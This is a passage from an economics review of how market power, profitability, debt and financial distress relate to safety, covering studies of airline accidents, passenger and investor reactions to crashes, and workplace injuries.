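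Takeover laws shield managers from investors but not from competitors, so Giroud and Mueller asked whether the same 30 laws had different effects in different industries. They followed 10,960 firms over the same years and used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. On average, the laws lowered a firm's yearly return on its assets by 0.6 percentage points, from a typical 7.4 percent. The fall was 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and 0.1 in the least concentrated fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak. Where competition was strong, the threat of losing customers seems to have kept managers working even when investors could no longer remove them.

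These results are good evidence for the quiet-life view, but neither study measured accidents or injuries, and a firm can become less efficient without becoming more dangerous. The protected companies kept old plants open longer, and old plants may be more hazardous. But they also paid their workers more, which may have kept experienced people, and some of the extra overhead may have paid for safety staff. Giroud and Mueller found no change in the volatility of firms' cash flow, so managers do not seem to have taken more or less financial risk. However, cash flow volatility is a poor guide to the risk of accidents so rare that most firms never have one.

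The two views rest on different assumptions about managers. Klein and Leffler assume that managers try to make the firm as valuable as possible, so they will worry about anything that threatens future rents. Hicks's monopolist would give up some of those rents for an easier life. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite a sample of large public companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of their firm. A chief executive with a 1 percent stake loses $1 million when the firm loses $100 million of future rents. He may also lose his job, but only if someone is in a position to dismiss him. A valuable market position is therefore more likely to make a firm careful where owners watch managers closely.

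### Which harms fall on a market leader

Even if a market leader's managers serve its owners perfectly, they will care more about some harms than others. Suppose a crash frightens people away from flying in general, which costs the industry $200 million in profit. The crash also does $200 million of harm to people on the ground, and the courts make the airline pay half of that. If airlines lose business in proportion to their size, the costs to the airline responsible are as follows.

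| Harm done by the crash | Airline with 5% of the market | Airline with 60% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost because fewer people fly ($200 million) | $10 million | $120 million |
| Harm to people on the ground ($200 million) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share of harm borne | about 28% | 55% |

The whole difference comes from the first row. Klein and Leffler explain that such losses spread because customers who cannot tell which firm made a bad product become warier of every firm that sells that kind of product. The larger the market share of the firm at fault, the more of the loss falls on it rather than on its competitors.

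People on the ground have no business with the airline that they could take elsewhere. How much the airline pays them after a crash depends on the courts and on whether it has the money, so a larger market share does not by itself make it bear more of their losses. A market leader is often richer than its rivals and so more able to pay, but so is a rich firm with a small share. Similarly, a town beside a chemical works gains nothing from the company's dominance of the chemical market unless the law makes the company pay for the harm it does to the town.

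A large market share makes an airline more exposed to a general fear of flying. It makes the airline less exposed when passengers are still willing to fly but want to avoid the airline that crashed, because many of those who would like to leave an airline with 60 percent of the market will have no other carrier to turn to.

For airlines, the general fear seems weak. According to Rose, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman estimated in 1988 that a fatal crash slightly reduced demand for other airlines in the years after deregulation, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After the eight largest accidents, which each killed at least 100 people, demand for the other airlines may have risen by about 1 percent for a month. The $200 million in the first row of the table is therefore probably far too high for most crashes, and a lower figure removes much of the leader's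 extra reason for care.

Insurance could also make a leader bear more of the harm. Moses and Savage write that premiums usually follow the whole industry's record. If a crash raises everyone's premiums, the largest airline pays the largest part of the increase. However, a 1989 study by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, which Rose also reviews, found that an airline's own premiums rose after a crash that was its fault. To the extent that insurers charge each airline for its own record, a small carrier cannot pass the cost to its competitors, and market share again makes no difference.

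An airline's market position may also vary by route. From its home airport, it may have no competitors on flights to a small town and five on flights to New York. Savage points out that an airline still has to choose one level of safety for its whole network, because the same crews, aircraft and mechanics serve many routes. Passengers on a monopoly route may therefore benefit from the care the airline takes to keep its customers on other routes, but they may also suffer from cuts it makes to match its rivals' fares.

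### Whose wishes a monopolist follows

The quiet-life view suggests that a monopolist will provide too little safety, but a monopolist that maximizes profit can provide too little or too much. Michael Spence showed in 1975 that such a firm chooses quality to suit its marginal customer, the one who would only just buy at the current price. When the firm improves its product, it can raise its price only by what the improvement is worth to that customer, whereas the benefit to society is the improvement's total value to all customers.

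Suppose a flight has 100 passengers and a safety measure would cost $600. The 50 business travellers value the measure at $10 each. The 50 holidaymakers value it at $4 each, and the current fare is the most they would pay without it. The measure is therefore worth $700 to the passengers, more than it costs. But the airline charges everyone the same fare and can raise it by only $4 without losing the holidaymakers. That would bring in $400, so the airline leaves the measure out.

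If the holidaymakers value the measure at $10 and the business travellers at $4, the airline can instead spend too much on safety. It can raise the fare by $10 and collect $1,000, because the business travellers would still rather pay than stay at home. It would then buy the measure even if it cost $900, although the passengers as a group value it at only $700.

Something similar to the second case may have happened under regulation, though for a different reason. Moses and Savage cite Alfred Kahn, the economist who had led the deregulation effort, as believing that the old rules produced too much quality in some respects, such as the number of flights. Airlines that could not cut their fares had to attract passengers in other ways. It is hard to say whether they also provided too much safety, because passengers do not notice careful inspections as they do convenient departure times.

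The same difficulty limits how far Spence's argument applies to safety. If passengers don't know about a safety measure, the airline cannot raise its fare, however much they would have paid for it. Savage uses this to explain why airlines of the same kind in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. In theory, two rivals should offer different levels of safety, because an airline known to be especially safe could charge more and would not have to match the other's fares. Savage concludes that an airline with above-average safety could not charge for it, because passengers would not notice.

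### How passengers and investors react to a crash

Passengers notice crashes, so crashes are the natural place to look for a market penalty. Borenstein and Zimmerman studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. Rose reports that they found virtually no effect on demand for the airline concerned while the government controlled fares and routes. After deregulation, the airline lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, most of it within two months of the crash.

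If that difference is real, it supports the view that protection makes firms lax, since passengers punished airlines only after the airlines had to compete for them. But the later estimate is based on 13 accidents, is at best marginally significant statistically, and may also reflect other changes in the industry.

The loss of traffic implies that the average airline lost more than $100 million in revenue, in 1990 dollars. Investors seem to have expected much less damage. After accidents with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell by about 1.3 percent on the first trading day, which reduced the company's value by an average of $12 million. (Moses and Savage give a figure of $4.5 million from the same research but don't say which year's dollars they use.) Rose doubts that the savings from carrying fewer passengers were large enough to explain the gap. The airlines with the largest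 estimated revenue losses were not the ones whose shares fell most, so one of the two measures may be mostly noise.

Mitchell and Maloney separated crashes by cause. After 34 crashes due to pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 2.3 percent over two days, or $31 million on average. Higher insurance premiums could explain about $10 million of that. After 22 crashes in which the carrier was not at fault, the fall was about half as large. Mitchell and Maloney took this to mean that investors penalize only airlines that are at fault, but Rose points out that the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

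Penalties of this size may or may not deter an airline. Suppose that a cut in maintenance saves $1 million a year and causes one extra fatal crash every 20 years. If a crash costs the owners $12 million, the expected penalty is $600,000 a year, so the cut is profitable. If a crash costs them $31 million, the expected penalty is $1.55 million a year, which is more than the cut saves.

Passengers who stay with an airline after a crash may be sensible, because one crash is weak evidence of how dangerous the airline is. Suppose one airline in ten is twice as dangerous as the rest, and nobody knows which. After an airline has a crash, the chance that it is a dangerous one rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. A passenger's best estimate of its risk rises by only about 7 percent, and few people would change a booking because of an increase that small.

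Rose argues that a weak reaction to crashes is consistent with two opposite accounts. Passengers may be ready to abandon any airline that lets its standards slip, so that none dares to, and the crashes that still happen are bad luck. Or passengers may be unable to tell a careful airline from a careless one, so that reputation gives airlines no reason to be careful. A secure leader's large rents give it a strong reason to be careful in the first account but not in the second, where cutting corners does not put those rents at risk.

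The largest market penalty in Rose's survey fell on an aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas. In May 1979 one of its DC-10s, flown by American Airlines, crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. The manufacturer lost about 10 percent of its stock-market value, or roughly $100 million, in four days. It lost another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10 indefinitely. After that announcement, shares of other airlines that flew the DC-10 fell 2.9 percent, while airlines without any were unaffected. McDonnell Douglas recovered part of its loss when new information pointed to poor maintenance as the likely cause.

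Passengers had little to do with investors' reaction to the 1979 DC-10 crash. A study of 18 routes found no systematic move away from the DC-10 in the six months after it. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks, but after eight weeks bookings were within 10 percent of their usual level. McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the rest of the market after that crash. Rose suggests that in 1979 investors may have been reacting mainly to what the FAA did and might do next, such as ordering expensive design changes. If so, a manufacturer's fear of a crash depends heavily on whether it believes the regulator would ground its aircraft.

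## Later airline studies of money and accidents

Rose found in 1990 that airlines tend to have fewer accidents after more profitable years. Her study left open whether the profit causes the improvement, whether each extra dollar helps as much as the last, and whether large airlines benefit at all. Most later researchers have reused American accident records, often for the same years, with a different measure of financial health or a different statistical model.

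### Why early studies found no link

The best-known study to find no significant link between airline profits and safety is Devra Golbe's 1986 paper, which came before Rose's. It compared operating profits with fatality rates in American data for 1952 to 1972, according to *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents using zero-inflated and over-dispersed panel data* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024). Rose thought that Golbe's sample, like those of other early studies, was too small to reveal a link.

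Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. In a Poisson model like Rose's, the standard error of the coefficient on profit is roughly

1 / (s·√N)

where s is the standard deviation of the airlines' margins and N is the number of accidents in the data. Rose had about 980 accidents and a standard deviation of 0.076, which gives 0.42. Her actual standard error was 0.54, because the formula ignores her control variables. If her estimate of −0.969 is the true effect, a study with the same spread of margins would find it statistically significant with about the following probabilities.

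| Accidents in the data | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 250 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 91% |

Adding control variables would lower all of these figures. Golbe also measured safety by deaths, which are even more erratic than accidents. Her failure to find a link is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. With 250 accidents, an estimate has to reach about −1.63 to be statistically significant, which is nearly 70 percent larger than the effect assumed here. Small studies that report a link therefore tend to exaggerate it.

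A longer record does not necessarily show a link between airlines' finances and deaths. In 1997 Adrangi and colleagues used data for 1938 to 1994 to test whether past profits predict airline deaths better than past deaths alone. According to Pérez-Granja and colleagues, none of the financial measures in the 1997 study was significant.

### Debt and bond ratings

Profit has a drawback as a measure of financial health, because an airline can raise it by neglecting safety. Cutting training raises this year's operating margin, while any extra accidents come later. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) made this criticism of Rose in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, as Phillips and Sertsios (2011) recount in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* If the criticism is right, Rose probably underestimated the benefit of profit, because airlines that skimped on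 safety would have shown high margins followed by more accidents, the opposite of the pattern she found.

Dionne and colleagues studied leverage, the extent to which a firm relies on debt rather than its owners' money. They fitted Poisson models to Canadian airline accidents between 1976 and 1987. In theory, more debt could make an airline safer, because borrowed money can pay for better aircraft. It could also make the airline more dangerous by creating moral hazard, a temptation to take risks at someone else's expense, since creditors bear part of the loss if the airline fails.

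The effect of debt on owners' incentive to prevent accidents may depend on the airline's financial health. Suppose an airline has $1 billion of assets and an accident would cost it $300 million. If it owes $200 million, the owners have $800 million in the business and would bear the whole loss. They would still bear all of it if the airline owed $600 million. Creditors begin to share the loss only when the debt passes $700 million, and at $900 million the owners can lose only $100 million. A healthy airline can therefore borrow to buy new aircraft without weakening its owners' incentive to prevent accidents, but a struggling one cannot.

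The Canadian results fit this pattern. The benefit of investment outweighed the moral hazard among financially healthy carriers, while the moral hazard was stronger among carriers in difficulty. This finding is more specific than Rose's and supports the argument about limited liability better than her results on margins did. However, airlines do not take on debt at random. Lenders may offer more to a healthy airline because they trust its managers, who may also be good at preventing accidents.

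Bond ratings measure the risk of default more directly. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, used a Poisson model to compare the ratings of American airlines with their mishaps between 1983 and 1998. Airlines with better ratings had fewer mishaps. (Pérez-Granja and colleagues give this result in their review of the literature but state the opposite in their introduction.)

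Phillips and Sertsios object that this study compares airlines only with each other. Good management could therefore explain both the ratings and the safety records. Fixed effects would not help much, because ratings seldom change. Many airlines also have no rating, and these are presumably the smaller ones, where Rose found the strongest effect.

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, returned to operating margins and extended the data to cover 1955 to 2002. They report an "inverse relationship between profitability and air carrier safety", especially among smaller regional carriers. Because they measure safety by accident rates, this probably means that more profitable airlines had lower accident rates and were therefore safer. Pérez-Granja and colleagues accordingly count the study as agreeing with Rose. Kalemba and Campa-Planas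 (2019), in *Safety and the Economic and Financial Performance in the Airline Industry*, take the phrase literally, to mean that more profitable airlines are less safe.

Even on that reading, the study does not independently confirm Rose's findings. Its 48 years of data include all 30 years that Rose studied, so much of the agreement may come from counting the same accidents twice. Raghavan and Rhoades also found that accidents per departure had increased since 1978, and they worried that the industry was growing faster than safety was improving. That trend affects all carriers and does not show whether the more profitable ones were safer.

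Safety may also increase profit, rather than the other way round. Kalemba and Campa-Planas tested this with 45 airlines from around the world for 2011 to 2015, using an index of each airline's safety record compiled by JACDEC, a German organisation that tracks crashes. They found that a better score had no significant effect on return on investment the following year, although safety did affect revenue. This counts slightly against reverse causation, but the test is weak. The index covers 30 years, so it changes little in five, and JACDEC publishes it only for the 60 airlines with the best scores. The study therefore leaves out the dangerous airlines, which would be the most useful to compare with the rest.

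### Whether safety spending is the missing step

The idea that profitable airlines are safer because they can afford precautions implies that they spend more on precautions and that this spending prevents accidents. Rose's 1987 figures seemed to contradict the second implication, since carriers that spent more on maintenance per mile had more accidents.

Zuozheng Wang, Christian Hofer and Martin Dresner offered a possible explanation in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry* (2013). They studied American carriers from 1991 to 2008 and measured financial condition with Altman's Z-score, a weighted sum of accounting ratios that analysts use to predict bankruptcy. They estimated several equations together, rather than just one, so that safety spending and accidents could affect each other.

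Pérez-Granja and colleagues report that safety investment was associated with fewer accidents, and that accidents led to more safety investment. A simple comparison of spending and accidents mixes these two effects. An airline that overhauls its maintenance after a bad year for accidents will look like a high spender with a poor record, even if the overhaul works. This may explain Rose's maintenance data.

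Wang and his colleagues found that financial condition was linked to accidents only indirectly, through safety investment. This is what the financing argument predicts, since it holds that money affects safety through what an airline spends on it. Once a model accounts for that spending, the airline's finances should explain little more about its accidents. Some reviewers nevertheless list the study as a negative result because it found no direct link.

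The study is better evidence that spending prevents accidents than that healthy airlines spend more. Pérez-Granja and colleagues call the indirect relationship between financial condition and safety "inverse", which leaves its direction as unclear as in Raghavan and Rhoades. To separate the two effects, models of this kind also need a factor that affects spending but not accidents, or the reverse. If the researchers choose that factor badly, the model can attribute too much to one effect and too little to the other.

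### Financial distress and bankruptcy

An airline trying to avoid bankruptcy may behave differently from one that is already bankrupt. Phillips and Sertsios tested this with two measures of service, mishandled baggage and on-time performance, but did not study accidents.

They measured financial distress with a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a firm defaults if its assets become worth less than its debts. Over one year, and ignoring any expected growth in the assets, the firm's distance from default is

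d = (ln(V/D) − σ²/2) / σ

where V is the value of the assets, D is the debt and σ is the yearly volatility of the assets. The probability of default is the chance that a normally distributed variable falls below −d. An airline with $1.5 billion of assets, $1 billion of debt and volatility of 20 percent has a default probability of about 3 percent. If its assets fall to $1.2 billion, the probability rises to 21 percent. The same fall would matter much less to an airline with little debt, even if both had the same operating margin.

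Phillips and Sertsios took their main prediction from a 1991 model by Vojislav Maksimovic and Sheridan Titman. When a distressed airline cuts quality, it saves money now and loses customers later, once they notice. Phillips and Sertsios describe the cut as "an involuntary loan from consumers." If the airline goes bankrupt before then, its creditors bear the loss of customers. If the cut saves it from bankruptcy, it can rebuild its reputation afterwards.

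Poor service can also cause financial trouble, so they needed something that affects an airline's finances without directly affecting its service. They used the tangibility of its assets, which is a reasonable but imperfect choice. An airline that owns its aircraft has more tangible assets than one that rents them, and if its aircraft are also older, their age may cause more delays.

Researchers found that as an airline's risk of default rose, its service got worse and it cut its fares. In bankruptcy, service improved compared with the period of distress, and fares fell further. The punctuality result also held when the researchers compared the same airline on the same route over time.

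The rules of Chapter 11 bankruptcy may explain the improvement. An American airline in Chapter 11 keeps flying while it reorganises. It has more cash because it can defer payments to most of its creditors and take out new loans that rank ahead of the old ones. Its managers also have more reason to think about the future, because they usually hope to run the company afterwards and have to persuade a judge that it can survive. Because both changes happen together, the study does not show which of them improves the service.

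It is uncertain whether safety follows the same course as service quality. A distressed airline has more to gain from cutting maintenance than baggage handling, because passengers take much longer to notice poor maintenance. On the other hand, inspectors can ground an airline for poor maintenance but not for losing luggage, and a crash is more likely than a late arrival to put a struggling airline out of business. If safety does follow service, an airline is most dangerous while it is trying to avoid bankruptcy, and passengers have no reason to panic when it files.

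### Airlines close to their profit targets

The studies so far mostly test whether accidents steadily fall or steadily rise as profit grows. Peter Madsen looked for a rise followed by a fall in a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which the *Journal of Management* published online in 2011. The study relates accidents to the gap between an airline's profit and its profit target. According to Brigham Young University, where Madsen worked, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its target and became less likely as it moved away in either direction.

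The data include 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. Madsen used a Poisson model that accounted for factors including departures, flight length, debt, maintenance and bankruptcy protection. He then repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents and found the same pattern.

The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) traces his approach to the behavioural theory of the firm, which Cyert and March set out in 1963. In that theory, managers do not try to earn as much as possible. They have an aspiration level, a profit that they regard as good enough, and they pay most attention to whether they will reach it. Their target depends on what the firm has earned before and often on what its rivals earn. A simple version is

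new target = w × old target + (1 − w) × last year's profit

with w between 0 and 1. If w is one half, an airline that aimed for a 6 percent return and earned 10 percent will aim for 8 percent next year. After several years at 10 percent, it will regard 10 percent as normal.

The target might matter for safety when an airline expects to finish close to it. Suppose an airline wants a profit of $50 million and could save $5 million by postponing some pilot training. If it expects to earn $47 million, the saving would let it meet the target. The saving would be too small to help if the airline expected $10 million, and unnecessary if it expected $100 million. A manager who expects $52 million may still postpone the training in case the forecast is slightly too high. Madsen doubts that managers make this trade deliberately. He thinks people unknowingly take risks to reach a goal.

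In Madsen's account, the airlines earning $10 million and $100 million are both safer than the one in the middle. This ranking fits neither of the views about money described earlier. If profit pays for safety, the airline earning $100 million should be the safest of the three and the one earning $10 million the most dangerous. If slack makes managers careless, the order should be reversed. A high profit also gives no lasting protection, because the target rises with it. An airline that earns 10 percent every year is as close to its target as one that earns 1 percent every year.

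The hump could also explain why earlier results disagreed. A straight line fitted to a sample of airlines mostly below their targets would suggest that profit makes airlines more dangerous, while one fitted to a sample mostly above their targets would suggest that profit makes them safer.

This finding is harder to reconcile with Rose's work. She used fixed effects to compare each carrier's margin with its own average, much like comparing it with a target based on the carrier's past. If accidents peaked near the target and fell equally on both sides, her coefficient should have been near zero, but she found fewer accidents after better years. This may be because she studied larger airlines, or because most of her data came from the years before deregulation.

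The hump may have causes other than managers' attention. An airline far below its target may park its oldest aircraft and lay off its newest pilots, while one far above it may buy new aircraft. Either change could reduce accidents per flight even if managers ignored the target.

The size of the effect is unclear. BYU puts it at a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident for every 10 percent deviation from the profit goal, but does not define the 10 percent. For an airline aiming at a 5 percent return, it could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the target, which is half a percentage point. The effect would be modest in the first case and very large in the second. Accounts of Madsen's findings also differ on the shape of the relationship. Pérez-Granja and colleagues describe him as finding more accidents below the target and fewer above it, but Madsen himself says that airlines are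 safest when they do much better or much worse than in the recent past.

An airline can be far below its profit target without being close to bankruptcy. One that usually earns 15 percent and now earns 5 percent has missed its target badly, but it can still pay its debts. Madsen's result is therefore compatible with the evidence that financial distress is dangerous. Airlines that are both near default and far below their targets would be a good test of the two, because Madsen's theory implies that they should be fairly safe, while limited liability implies that they should be among the most dangerous.

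### Studies since 2020

Fuel prices offer a cleaner test of cause and effect, because an airline's safety record cannot affect the price of oil. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, used monthly totals for large American carriers from June 1990 to December 2014, covering 1,628 accidents and serious incidents. A 10 percent rise in the price of jet fuel preceded an 8 to 9 percent rise in accidents three months later. Given the standard error, the rise in accidents could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 percent.

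That is more than Rose's estimate implies. Fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of an airline's operating expenses, so a 10 percent price rise adds 2 or 3 percent to its costs. If it cannot raise fares, its margin falls by 2 or 3 points, and by Rose's coefficient its accidents should rise by about 2 or 3 percent. Fuel prices may also affect safety in other ways. Stamolampros mentions that airlines may carry less reserve fuel, which leaves pilots fewer alternatives when something goes wrong. But his estimate may be too high. The effect of fuel prices was significant only with a delay of three months, and there is no strong theoretical reason to expect an effect after three months but not after two.

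Stamolampros also tested whether managers or stressed employees were responsible. Violations of workplace safety rules per inspection increased after fuel prices rose. Accidents were linked to these violations but not to employees' ratings of their airlines on the website Glassdoor, so he attributes the effect to managers. However, the test assumes that fuel prices affect accidents only through whatever the violations measure, which is close to assuming his conclusion. He also had 286 months of data on violations but only 80 on ratings, so an effect of employee stress would have been harder to detect.

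Pérez-Granja and colleagues (2024) again followed individual airlines. Their data cover 94 American passenger carriers in each quarter from 1991 to 2018 and include about 450 accidents. They compared profit relative to operating costs with accidents in the next quarter, using a Poisson model with fixed effects much like Rose's. Their coefficient was +0.970, with a standard error of 0.315. It is opposite in sign to Rose's coefficient of −0.969 and more precisely estimated, although the two studies' measures of profit are not identical.

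Pérez-Granja and colleagues blame the model. An airline has no accident in most quarters, and they think that a Poisson model cannot handle so many zeros. They prefer a zero-inflated model, which assumes that some quarters carry no risk at all. The expected number of accidents is then

(1 − F) × λ

where F is the probability that the quarter is free of risk and λ is the expected number of accidents if it is not. They found that higher profit raises both F and λ.

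The two effects work against each other. In the paper's estimates, a rise of 10 points in the profit measure increases λ by about 31 percent and nearly triples the odds of a risk-free quarter. Expected accidents then fall by a third if F starts at 50 percent, but rise by a fifth if it starts at 5 percent. The paper's summary, that profitable airlines are less likely to have an accident but have more of them once one occurs, is misleading because the model does not follow airlines after an accident, and λ also applies to quarters without accidents.

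A quarter with no risk is also implausible, because every flight carries some. At an average of 0.1 accidents per quarter, even an ordinary Poisson distribution produces no accidents 90 percent of the time, so a large number of zeros does not by itself need a special explanation. The zero-inflated model did fit the data better, and it predicted the years 2011 to 2018 somewhat better. But much of its information about λ comes from quarters with more than one accident, of which there were fewer than 40. Some of the financial data also look unreliable. For example, one airline's income in one quarter was about 51 times its operating costs.

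Pérez-Granja and colleagues sorted airlines by profit and expected fewer accidents in the most and least profitable quarters of the sample than in the middle. This resembles Madsen's hump-shaped pattern, but they counted accidents rather than accidents per flight. Large airlines operate more flights and probably have less extreme profit margins, so the middle of the sample may have more accidents simply because it contains more large airlines.

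Their clearest result is that when more profitable airlines had accidents, fewer people died. This agrees with Rose's finding that profit has a larger effect on fatal accidents, although only 11 airlines in the sample had any deaths. Incidents had no relationship with profit.

A student project at the University of Essex, *Are Unprofitable Airlines More Likely to Be Unsafe?* (2023), divided 40 American airlines by size, as Rose had, using data from 2010 to 2019. Higher margins went with fewer accidents at small and medium airlines and with more accidents at large ones. The student suggests that mergers had weakened competition among the large carriers, but the model has no measure of competition. The data also need checking, because the average accident rate for 2010 works out at 92 per million departures, about 30 times the rate in Rose's sample for the early 1980s. A few very small carriers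 could raise such an average, but hardly by that much.

All three data sets end before 2020, so none of them covers the airlines' losses during the pandemic.

### What survives

| Study | Data | Financial measure | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golbe (1986) | US, 1952–1972 | Operating profit | No clear link | Too few accidents |
| Dionne and colleagues | Canada, 1976–1987 | Debt relative to equity | Debt is harmful at weak airlines, not at healthy ones | Well-run airlines may find it easier to borrow |
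| Noronha and Singal | US, 1983–1998 | Bond ratings | Better ratings, fewer mishaps | Compares different airlines |
| Raghavan and Rhoades | US, 1955–2002 | Operating margin | Probably the same as Rose's | Includes all of Rose's years |
| Wang and colleagues (2013) | US, 1991–2008 | Bankruptcy score | Finances matter only through safety spending | Depends on the assumed structure |
| Phillips and Sertsios | US airlines | Probability of default | Service worsens in distress and recovers in bankruptcy | Does not measure safety |
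| Madsen (2011) | US, 1990–2007 | Distance from profit target | Most accidents close to the target | Other changes could produce the hump |
| Stamolampros | US, 1990–2014 | Fuel price | More accidents after price rises | Appears only after three months |
| Pérez-Granja and colleagues | US, 1991–2018 | Profit relative to costs | Direction depends on the model | Assumes some quarters have no risk |

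Rose's result is best supported for small airlines. Raghavan and Rhoades also found the link strongest among them, as did Dionne's group in Canada, according to Pérez-Granja and colleagues. The evidence for large airlines remains poor. The main exception is the evidence from bond ratings, since rated airlines are probably large, but ratings cannot separate the effect of money from that of good management.

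Later studies have weakened the case for a linear relationship between airlines' finances and safety. The Canadian results suggest that the same debt can be harmless to one airline and dangerous to another, and Madsen's suggest that profit matters mainly in relation to a target. Neither result is secure enough to replace Rose's, but together they make it unwise to assume that each additional point of profit margin always improves safety by the same amount.

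The hardest question is whether an airline's finances affect its accident rate. Wang and his colleagues, Madsen, and Pérez-Granja and colleagues all studied American airlines in largely the same years, so they must have counted many of the same accidents. They reached three different conclusions, which suggests that the choice of model matters at least as much as the data. Fuel prices provide the best evidence that financial pressure causes accidents, but that evidence concerns the industry as a whole and depends on one particular time lag. A shortage of money probably makes some small or distressed airlines more dangerous, but these studies give no good reason to think that a large, solvent airline becomes safer by earning more.

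## Debt, earnings pressure and injuries at work

Injuries at work are much more common than airline accidents, which makes it easier to detect whether money affects safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied American workplaces with an average of 353 employees, about 4 percent of whom had an injury each year. A workplace of that size has about 15 injuries a year, whereas the average airline in Rose's sample had 1.3 accidents.

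The records come from a yearly survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers in the survey must log any injury that causes death or loss of consciousness, needs more than first aid, or keeps someone from their normal work. Cohn and Wardlaw linked these logs to the accounts of 2,251 listed companies for 2002 to 2009, which gave about 43,700 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces. Nearly 8,000 of these workplaces appear more than once, which makes fixed effects possible.

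Employers fill in the injury logs themselves, so under-reporting is a risk, as it is with airline incidents. Also, a company with fifty factories has only one level of debt each year, so the data can reveal less about debt than one might expect from the huge number of injuries.

### Debt and sudden changes in cash

Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by about 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year (95 percent confidence interval: less than 1 percent to about 11 percent). Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries, but debt in later years did not, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt. Still, they don't regard this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

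Cohn and Wardlaw's results for cash flow, their closest measure of profit, are less clear. Companies with higher cash flow had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared in comparisons of the same workplace over time.

When the price of a metal rises, a mine earns more but also loses more for every hour it stops work to fix a hazard. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), a study of American metal mines, found that price rises substantially increased injury rates and breaches of safety rules. Events that only gave the mines more cash lowered injury rates. A profitable year may therefore make a workplace safer by supplying money but more dangerous by making it busier.

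To isolate the effect of money, researchers need companies to gain or lose cash for reasons unrelated to how busy their workplaces are. Cohn and Wardlaw used three such events:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a one-time tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. They brought home $312 billion.
- Credit markets seized up in August 2007. Companies with large debts about to fall due had trouble replacing them, although they had mostly chosen the due dates before anyone expected a crisis.
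- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008. An oil producer can spend some of the extra money on its other businesses, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at workplaces that oil producers owned outside oil and gas extraction.

In each case, they applied difference-in-differences to matched pairs of affected and unaffected workplaces.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
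|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | Companies with foreign profits gained | Down 2.4% | Only marginally significant |
| Credit crisis | Companies with debt due soon lost | Up 2.8% | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price | Oil producers' other workplaces gained | Down about 2% when the price doubles | Only 19 companies |

Cohn and Wardlaw calculate from these results that a change of one standard deviation in cash flow goes with a change of 8 to 12 percent in injuries. But one standard deviation is 14.6 percent of a company's assets, which is more than the average company's cash flow for a year. The size of the effect also depends on the model. The estimated fall in injuries after the tax holiday is about 7 percent with a Poisson model instead of 2.4 percent.

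None of these tests is conclusive alone, but together they are more convincing, because the events mostly affected different companies and a hidden difference between the groups would have had to produce the same pattern three times. The tax holiday and the rise in oil prices also reduced injuries more at companies with more debt, as one would expect if a shortage of money had been the problem.

### Why companies underinvest when injuries are costly

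Injuries seem to be expensive for shareholders too. Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its market value the next year was lower by about 6.1 percent of its assets. They call this 6.1 percent of firm value, but the average company in their sample was worth about 1.7 times its assets, so the difference is closer to 4 percent of firm value. They estimate that each injury costs the company about $99,000, including higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and insurance, but warn that this figure is rough. Badly run companies may also have both low values and many injuries.

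If the estimate is even roughly right, some companies are passing up profitable safety measures. Suppose a company could spend $150,000 on training that would prevent one injury in each of the next three years. The training would save it nearly $300,000, but the company needs the cash for an upcoming loan payment. Cohn and Wardlaw report that companies generally don't track what they spend on safety. One exception, the oil and gas driller Patterson-UTI, estimated that it spent $150 million on safety between 2001 and 2010, or 7 percent of its total income. A company short of cash could save a lot by cutting a budget of that size.

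A company that breaks safety rules is unlikely to get caught. Inspectors from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts visited fewer than 1.2 percent of American workplaces in 2012.

Employers also avoid part of the cost of injuries if workers are afraid to claim compensation. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied states that stopped employers from firing workers for making such claims or for reporting wrongdoing. Injuries fell substantially, and the protections account for 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. As with the Texas drillers, firms took more care when they had to pay for more of the harm they caused.

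### More debt but fewer violations

Filer and Golbe (2003), in *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, seem to contradict Cohn and Wardlaw. They studied thirteen American industries from 1972 to 1987 and found that firms with more debt had safer workplaces, but only when their operating margins were fairly low. Among firms with the lowest margins, those with higher margins were also safer.

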